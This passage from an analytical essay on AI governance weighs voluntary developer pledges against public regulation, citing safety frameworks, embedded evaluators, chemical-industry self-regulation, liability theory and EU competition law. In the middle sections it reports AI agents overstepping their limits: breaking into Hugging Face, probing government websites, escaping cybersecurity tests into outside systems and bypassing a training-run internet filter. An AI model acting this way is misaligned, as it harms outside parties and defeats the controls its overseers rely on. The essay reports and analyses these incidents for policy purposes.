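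At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including many of the same ones, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model, which could cost it much more than the earlier promises. However, each company could choose its own thresholds, and no one could force it to keep to them.

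Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were among the signatories. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed Z.ai as having no published framework and advised Mistral to publish a full one. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded the previous winter, four got a lower grade and one got a higher one.

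These grades are weak evidence for premise 3 because they mostly measure the reviewers' opinion of a company's practices. A company that promised little can keep all its promises and still get an F. The reviewers are also not neutral. One of them, Stuart Russell, signed both letters to the EU. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

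The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. This finding is much more useful because anyone can check it against the companies' own documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

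### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

The best-known of these pledges was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

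Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends to the whole industry, and explains that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which concern models able to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by squeezing two years of it into one:

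- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument about its own. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

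In terms of the payoff table, firm A promises to test if B is far behind or if B tests too, but promises nothing if B releases early. The first condition closely resembles a result from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as much care as its lead allows. So Anthropic still promises to delay mainly when it would lose relatively little by delaying.

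Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved blurry, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies were still inconclusive about whether they were dangerous. The US government had done little about AI safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels, such as protection of model weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

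A member of Anthropic's board wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase comes from Ulysses, who knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them sing, so he had his crew tie him to the mast to prevent it. This is probably the most famous example of a credible commitment.

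Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on the idea. According to the policy's version history, the company disclosed small lapses of its own in 2024, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and other developers copied the framework. Anthropic writes that it could introduce these safeguards "at reasonable costs", so the safeguards don't show what it would have done if the costs had been much higher.

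Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its defence, Anthropic had always described the policy as a document it would revise, and it announced the change openly. By its own account, no situation had yet arisen in which pausing alone would have let less careful rivals get ahead. These points bear on whether Anthropic was honest, but they matter much less for premise 3, because a promise that a company can rewrite before it becomes hard to keep does not protect outsiders in the case they care about.

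Anthropic's best argument for the change is that pausing alone would make the world less safe. If that is true, a responsible company should not promise to pause alone, and voluntary promises by single companies cannot deliver a pause. This supports premise 3. Anthropic seems to agree, since its policy describes third-party governance of all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation, as likely the best way to implement its recommendations.

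Anthropic is no longer obliged to pause, but it clarified in April that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks this appropriate. Some critics therefore go too far, such as Russell, who claims in the Future of Life Institute's summary of its index that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

### A test that a developer can decline

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models only by agreement with their developers. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, described this as the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Similar American organisations got access. A week earlier, the institute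 had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Anthropic has not explained why it refused Britain access to its new model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected a request from the US government, but nobody had confirmed this. The suspicion is plausible because the US had used export controls in June to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

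If the suspicion is right, the case hardly supports premise 3, which is about companies giving way to commercial pressure. It would show instead that one government can undo another's voluntary arrangement with a company. If the decision was Anthropic's own, the case fits the premise better, although there is no sign that the company ever promised to submit every model. A commentary on Mondaq argues that the episode exposed the limits of the UK's voluntary approach. That is true whatever the reason, because the institute could not demand the model and Anthropic did not have to explain why it withheld it.

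### When developers did stop

Developers also stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, even though stopping hurt them significantly. Anyone testing premise 3 fairly has to count these cases as evidence against it, or at least consider how much weight they deserve.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and was meant to prepare the models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. After Anthropic's models escaped from cybersecurity tests and got into the systems of outside organisations, the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused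 its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A two-week pause is a meaningful concession. If the best closed models are only about four months ahead of those that anyone can download, two weeks is roughly an eighth of the lead. But a company whose agents have just broken into another company has many reasons to stop. It has to find out what went wrong, and it knows that regulators, courts and customers are watching. Pausing after the break-in doesn't show that the company would have paused to prevent it.

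OpenAI's next pause is harder to dismiss. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. This was a very broad response to a small escape. However, the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The company had disclosed these only hours before, so embarrassment may have contributed to the decision.

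The best evidence that developers can restrain themselves is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October but shelved it because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI acted before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. The decision was probably expensive, since frontier companies earn much of their revenue from their newest models. It was also not inevitable, since the Future of Life Institute had noted in July that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

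There are two reasons not to give the case more weight than that. OpenAI may have shelved the model partly for Zuckerberg's reason, that customers would not want such an agent. OpenAI also made the decision at the end of a summer when its agents had been in the news for months, so it isn't clear that it would have done the same without that coverage.

The list of pauses is also biased, because companies announce when they stop but nobody publishes a list of the times they should have stopped and didn't. California made this kind of accusation when it sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on whether this is true, but if it is, the pauses came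 late.

The pauses show that developers sometimes hold back even when it is to their disadvantage. They are weaker evidence against premise 3, which is only about whether promises hold *reliably*. OpenAI alone decided when to stop, and it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start again. Its next management could decide differently without breaking any rule.

### Evaluators inside the companies

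Outside evaluators could make a company's promises more credible by letting others see whether it keeps them. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same.

Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. They also wanted developers not to own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie its pay to its findings.

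On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and nobody can fine a company that ignores it. It also isn't very specific. According to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves open what that evaluator may see or publish. Its terms alone do not make the Accord a credible commitment, though breaking it so soon after a White House ceremony would be embarrassing.

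The companies have since acted on their pledges to different degrees:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
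| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, was a poor fit with the open letter. The large consulting firm already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's evaluators won't necessarily go easy on Anthropic, but the firm has its own conflict of interest if an unwelcome finding could cost it other business.

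METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began work with Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that METR's staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except for user data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can ask for redactions in categories the two agreed in advance. A company would not normally choose to show outsiders this much, so it is fair to count this as a promise Anthropic has so far kept.

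OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, two months after Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio reported both views in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

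The rules on conversations are particularly restrictive. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise publishes the conditions under which its staff will work. Readers of the eventual reports should therefore at least be able to see some of the gaps.

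Employees may be nervous about talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot easily establish who is right. But if colleagues believe the two men, they could tell evaluators less, whether or not the claim is true.

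Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. On his reading, OpenAI had made a specific promise and a vague one, and measured itself against the vague one. A developer can easily do this when nobody else has the authority to decide which promise it should be judged against.

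The pilots may still improve, and OpenAI now has four groups of outsiders inside the company, more than before. But evaluators can only report what they find, and inspectors alone changed nothing in the original payoff table. Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

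### What happened in the chemical industry

AI companies' voluntary promises are too recent for anyone to compare companies that made them with similar companies that did not. Such a comparison is possible in the chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. The programme initially had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

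Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the US government's register of toxic releases to compare each chemical plant's emissions with those of plants of a similar size in the same line of business, giving more weight to more poisonous substances. Firms that polluted more for their size and type were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

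A likely explanation is that membership gave polluters some of their cleaner colleagues' good reputation without anyone checking that they had earned it. The study cannot prove this, because firms chose whether to join and members may have differed from non-members in other ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this self-selection in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), and estimated that plants in the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it.

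The AI industry may do better because its handful of frontier developers can watch each other more easily than hundreds of chemical firms could. Members of its safety association, the Frontier Model Forum, also seem to compare better with non-members than the chemical association's members did. In Wang and colleagues' study, the Forum's six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. But that comparison relies on what companies publish about themselves, while King and Lenox could look at what plants released. The chemical association eventually stopped relying on its members' word and required them to have outside auditors certify how they managed safety and pollution.

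## What a public authority can do that developers cannot

The chemical industry's association could require audits only of companies that wanted to remain members, but a public authority can impose duties on every company that does business in its territory, including those that object. Premise 4 is that an authority can use this power to correct the developers' conflict of interest.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early, detailed case for public rules. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed, although not every listed author endorsed every claim. The paper identifies three problems with frontier models. Dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. Safeguards can fail after release because users keep finding ways around them. Models can also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta shared LLaMA only with researchers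 who applied for it, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. The paper concludes that rules must cover the development of a model as well as its use.

The case for government involvement rests on developers' incentives, since a very conscientious developer could deal with all three problems on its own. A public authority has four powers that could change those incentives or take a decision away from developers.

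### Binding every competitor at once

A law could fine firms for early release, lowering its payoff in the table by 4. A firm that released early would then gain 4 if its rival tested and lose 1 if its rival also released early. Each firm would do better by testing whatever the other did, so neither would have to trust the other.

Amodei now asks for a law of this kind. He wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. Among other measures, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A company that did this alone could fall up to three months behind its competitors with each new model, which would not happen if every company had to wait.

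A law can apply to foreign companies that want to sell in the jurisdiction that passed it, so the EU can bind American developers as long as they want European customers. It cannot bind a developer that stays out of that market, and such a developer would gain on the others.

A uniform rule also burdens small companies more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies for smaller ones. Exempting less capable models would address much of the objection, but as Ya Libnan notes, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

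### Compelling disclosure

The researchers who scored the White House promises had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. A public authority can demand unpublished information by requiring regular reports and sending in auditors, and it can protect employees who report dangers. A 2025 California law, SB 53, already requires major AI companies to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

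A right of access would have changed the dispute over Mythos 5.1, because a public authority could have insisted on testing the model or at least on an explanation. Whistleblower protection might also help with disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals. If the law covered conversations with outside evaluators, a court could examine why the employees had to leave, and their colleagues would not have to guess.

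Disclosure is of limited use if the developer has never looked for the danger, so a duty to report should usually come with a duty to test. The reports can also be dangerous, because a file explaining how a model helps make a virus more infectious would be valuable to a terrorist who stole it from the developer or the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advise regulators to collect only what they clearly need and to show it to few people.

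### Imposing penalties

In the worked example of the precaution, the firm skipped the tests in three cases, which left it an average of €100 million better off each time. A fine of slightly more than €100 million would change its decision in all three cases if the authority always found out. If inspectors discovered only one in four skipped precautions, the fine would have to exceed €400 million.

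A fine works here where the threat of damages did not, because the firm owes it for skipping the tests, before anyone is hurt. No victim has to prove which model an attacker used, and the firm does not need enough money to pay for a catastrophe. But real fines might have to be much larger than the one in the example. Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a month, so a few weeks' head start could be worth far more than €100 million.

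Anderljung and colleagues also discuss penalties other than fines. An authority can publish the names of companies that break the rules, or shut the worst offenders out of the market. American law allows the securities regulator to bar people from serving as directors of listed companies. A similar rule could influence managers who own shares in a developer and might otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business.

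### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Testing may show that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but not whether the model's benefits justify that risk. Someone has to decide how much danger other people should live with. At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI companies each promised to choose their own threshold for intolerable risk, which left this decision to them.

A public authority has a claim to choose the risk threshold because the people exposed to the risk can vote for the legislature that gave it the task. It has no special insight into where the threshold should be, and its claim would hold even if a developer's engineers were much better than officials at measuring whether a model had crossed it.

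An authority can require developers to get a licence before they act. Anderljung and colleagues consider a licence for releasing frontier models, like the one for new drugs. They also discuss licences for developing them, because a thief can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally first. Other fields already have controls at the development stage. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they may fly, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs must register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless describe licensing as justified only for the riskiest activities and possibly excessive for the models of 2023.

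*From Principles to Rules* (2024), co-written by Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, recommends that regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks acceptable, and supervise developers closely. Regulators would then replace the principles with more detailed rules as they learned which tests and safeguards work. This would avoid fixing today's methods in law, but it would give developers more room to interpret their duties in the meantime, so the approach requires capable supervisors.

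Politicians and developers have since proposed much stronger powers. Amodei would let a government block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, thinks companies' voluntary pledges are not enough on their own, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). He wants an EU team of experts who could join the development and testing of the most advanced systems and slow or stop work they considered risky. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report a danger but cannot stop the work.

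The American politicians Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders think even this is too weak, and propose to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build such AI first and its benefits are great. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as whether anyone can build the technology safely, and partly about which risks are worth taking. The head of a developer has no better claim than anyone else to decide the second question. Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but pointing out that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

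The European Commission received advice on the same question on 16 November 2026. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which gives it independent ethical advice, published a joint statement with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The Commission itself called a joint statement by the two groups unusual, as DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) notes. They argued that traditional safeguards no longer suffice for AI, and gave four main pieces of advice:

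- The EU should not weaken its existing laws. It should enforce the AI Act effectively and let the rules evolve with the technology, despite outside pressure.
- The pace should depend on the danger. Low-risk uses can advance faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.
- Europe should be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them.
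- It should build a system for continuous learning about safety, in which people report incidents and study near misses as well as failures.

The advice on pace is the most useful for the fourth power because it has the authority consider whether a mistake can be corrected, as well as the expected harm. Two uses may have the same expected harm, but a regulator can correct a mistake about only one of them. Neither group can oblige the Commission to follow any of this advice, and the statement's abstract contains no threshold between low and high risk.

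### Making developers pay for the harm instead

An authority might not need these powers if the courts made developers pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, and it can work out for itself which precautions are worth their cost. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist who works on law, proposed four tests for choosing between this approach, known as liability, and safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. He asks who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

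The first test, knowledge, favours liability when companies know more than officials about the dangers of their activity and the cost of reducing them. A regulator without this knowledge may demand a precaution that costs more than it saves, or overlook a cheap and effective one. Frontier developers know more than anyone else about their own models, so this test may favour leaving the decisions to them.

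Developers' advantage in knowledge over a regulator is smaller than it looks. A developer may misjudge the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and its conflict of interest pushes its estimate down. An authority that receives incident reports from every developer may also notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. These points weaken the argument for leaving governance to developers but don't refute it, and a poorly informed regulator could still make matters worse.

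As in the worked example, liability gives a company no reason to worry about damage beyond the value of what it owns. For the richest developers, the second test therefore favours regulation mainly for catastrophic harm, which is also the harm that worries most supporters of public rules. For smaller developers, it favours regulation for much less severe harm too, because they own less.

A company also takes too little care if it expects that victims will not sue or cannot prove their case. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke into its systems, but victims of misuse may never learn which model the criminals used. And if thousands of people each lose a little money to an AI-assisted fraud, few will bother to sue. This is a stronger argument for regulating misuse than for regulating accidents that can easily be traced to a developer.

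Regulation costs more to administer than liability when accidents are rare, because a regulator must supervise even careful companies, while courts and lawyers cost money only when someone has been harmed. But there are so few frontier developers that supervising them need not cost much compared with the possible damage. Even 1,000 officials at €200,000 each would cost €200 million a year, the same as one precaution in the worked example. The full cost would also include what companies spend on complying and the cost of any useful products they had to delay.

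The tests do not all favor the same approach. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), showed that neither regulation nor liability is necessarily better, and that using both is generally best. Regulation falls short because regulators lack perfect information, and liability falls short because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay.

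Suppose an authority requires two months of testing for every frontier model. One developer privately knows that its new model is unusually good at breaking into computers. The rule would let it stop after two months, but the risk of having to pay damages gives it a reason to continue. Another developer has too little money to be deterred much by that risk, but the rule still makes it test for two months. If Shavell is right, the EU's decision to shelve its AI liability rules made the regulator's job harder, because the remaining rules have to prevent harms that liability could have helped prevent.

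### Leaving inspection to private auditors

Private auditors could supply expertise that a government lacks, without the need for a large public office. California tried to encourage this with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Both deal mainly with who may call themselves an independent auditor and on what conditions.

SB 813 creates a voluntary framework in which independent verification organisations will assess the risks of AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. McNerney, the state senator who sponsored the bill, calls it the first framework of its kind in the United States. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. A state body, the Government Operations Agency, directs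 the scheme and convenes people to identify safety standards. The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027.

AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. Such a register is much more useful once another law makes the audits compulsory.

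An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further than the final one in at least one respect, by creating a separate state commission for AI standards and safety. According to the California State Assembly, the commission would have written one set of standards for the minimum that California law requires and another for systems that substantially exceed it. It would also have set procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register.

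Independence rules can forbid an auditor from owning shares in a developer or selling it other services. But if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, most of the developer's conflict of interest passes to the auditor. Suppose one audit firm has failed three of its last ten clients and another has failed none. A developer worried about its new model will probably prefer the second. Auditors know this, so those who want more work have a reason to be lenient.

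In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

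AI models are harder to measure than smoke, and the experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each change mattered. They still suggest that private auditors can do good work when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays them. A public authority is well placed to choose and pay auditors, and it can also make audits compulsory. Private auditing may therefore work best as a tool of public regulation, with private staff doing much of the technical work.

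### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for developers to try to escape the race by agreeing among themselves to test more or move more slowly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". An agreement to slow AI development comes close to that description, even if the companies have good intentions.

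The article exempts an agreement if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. A shared method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons could probably meet these conditions. Huijts distinguishes such safety cooperation from agreements that limit output or protect established companies. A joint limit on the speed of development is much harder to defend, because the companies would have to show that nothing less restrictive would have worked.

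The second condition fits AI safety poorly because the people who benefit most from a safer model may never have bought it, while competition law looks mainly at the effects on customers. The Commission's guidelines do count benefits to society if the customers substantially overlap with the people who benefit. So many Europeans use AI that a developer might pass this test, but relying on it would carry a considerable legal risk.

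Amodei wrote in September that AI companies in the United States would need a waiver from antitrust (competition) law to coordinate the pace of development. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Public support for the same idea does not prove that the companies made an agreement, and the suit may fail. But it shows why a company's lawyers might advise it to keep quiet about what it wants its rivals to do.

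In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the requested exemption "a ruse". Even if Amodei is sincere, the leading companies could use an exemption to protect their position, and the public would have to trust them to restrict only what was dangerous.

A law avoids most of the competition-law problem raised by agreements between developers. If a legislature requires every developer to wait 90 days, the companies that obey have not made an agreement. They may lose some freedom to compete, but a body that answers to the public has decided where and why. A government could instead grant a narrow exemption and supervise the developers' talks, but supervising them would take much of the same knowledge as writing rules.

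### Governments have conflicts of interest too

The argument so far is about an authority that wants only to protect the public. Real governments also want economic growth, military strength and votes, and some of these aims give them the same reason to hurry that developers have.

Europe's industrial policy shows how close the Commission's aims can be to those of the developers it supervises. After EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of some €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories". The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the leaders heard from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, which the Commission supervises. Strict enforcement against Mistral could damage a company that Europe hopes will succeed, and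 strict enforcement against its American rivals could help it.

On 30 November, two weeks after the ethicists and scientists advised against weakening the rules, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI published a plan that listed simpler rules as one of four ways to speed up progress. Infostart's *EU* (2026) reports that he wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity and lists defence among six priority sectors. Simpler rules need not be weaker, but the Commission is receiving conflicting advice.

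National governments are similarly divided. In one letter, Finland and Estonia asked for investment in European frontier models and an independent ability to evaluate such models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE au nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. When other ministers called for a global safety agreement on 1 December, Germany's digital minister stressed that Europe needed to catch up, UA.News reported. His ministry had already said that halting AI development in Europe was unworkable, trend reported in September in *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*.

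Military use creates a sharper conflict, because an army may want the abilities that worry a safety regulator, such as skill at breaking into computers. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the EU has left this area largely to national governments. Elections add pressure against strict rules, because voters notice when a factory closes or a useful service arrives late, but not when good rules prevent a disaster. After a serious accident, that pressure may reverse, and politicians may pass harsh rules that don't address its cause.

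These conflicts weaken premise 4, especially when the race is between countries. Two governments that each fear the other will build powerful AI first are much like firms A and B, and neither can pass a law that binds both. Within a single market, a government is still better placed than a developer to govern AI. Its revenue does not depend on sales of one model, and many of the people it puts at risk are its own voters. People can also challenge its decisions in ways they cannot challenge a company's.

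EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for its legal decisions, so outsiders can compare those reasons with the evidence and with earlier cases. A company can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision against it. The European Parliament can question commissioners in public. It can also force the whole Commission to resign if two-thirds of the votes cast, and more than half of all members, support the motion.

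Courts protect companies from excessive enforcement better than they protect the public from weak enforcement. A developer facing a large fine has a strong reason to sue and can afford good lawyers. If the Commission decides not to investigate, there may be no decision to challenge, and people who might later be harmed will rarely have the right to bring a case. This gap is serious because industrial policy and military interests are more likely to make a government too lenient than too strict. Parliament and the press therefore have to provide most of the scrutiny of weak enforcement, and they can do so only if officials publish which cases they chose not to pursue as well as those they did.

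A government can also separate the people who promote an industry from those who keep it safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission once did both for nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The European Commission, however, both supervises frontier AI and promotes the European AI industry.

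## How the EU's rules for the most capable models work

The AI Act nearly had no binding duties for these models because some member countries wanted to promote European AI companies. In November 2023, the European Parliament was negotiating the final text with the Council, where ministers from the member countries meet. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this plan.

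The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then usually called, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would have published data sheets with their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. A company could have faced sanctions only after breaching the code repeatedly, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Firm A in the payoff table would therefore still have earned 8 by releasing early, at least the first few times.

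The paper mainly argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. This is true of many harms. A model that is harmless in a recipe app can discriminate against people when an employer uses it to rank job applicants. But a small company that builds an app on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it, and regulating apps does not address a thief who copies the model itself. The governments also had an industrial motive. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) names Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France as companies that pressed for lighter rules.

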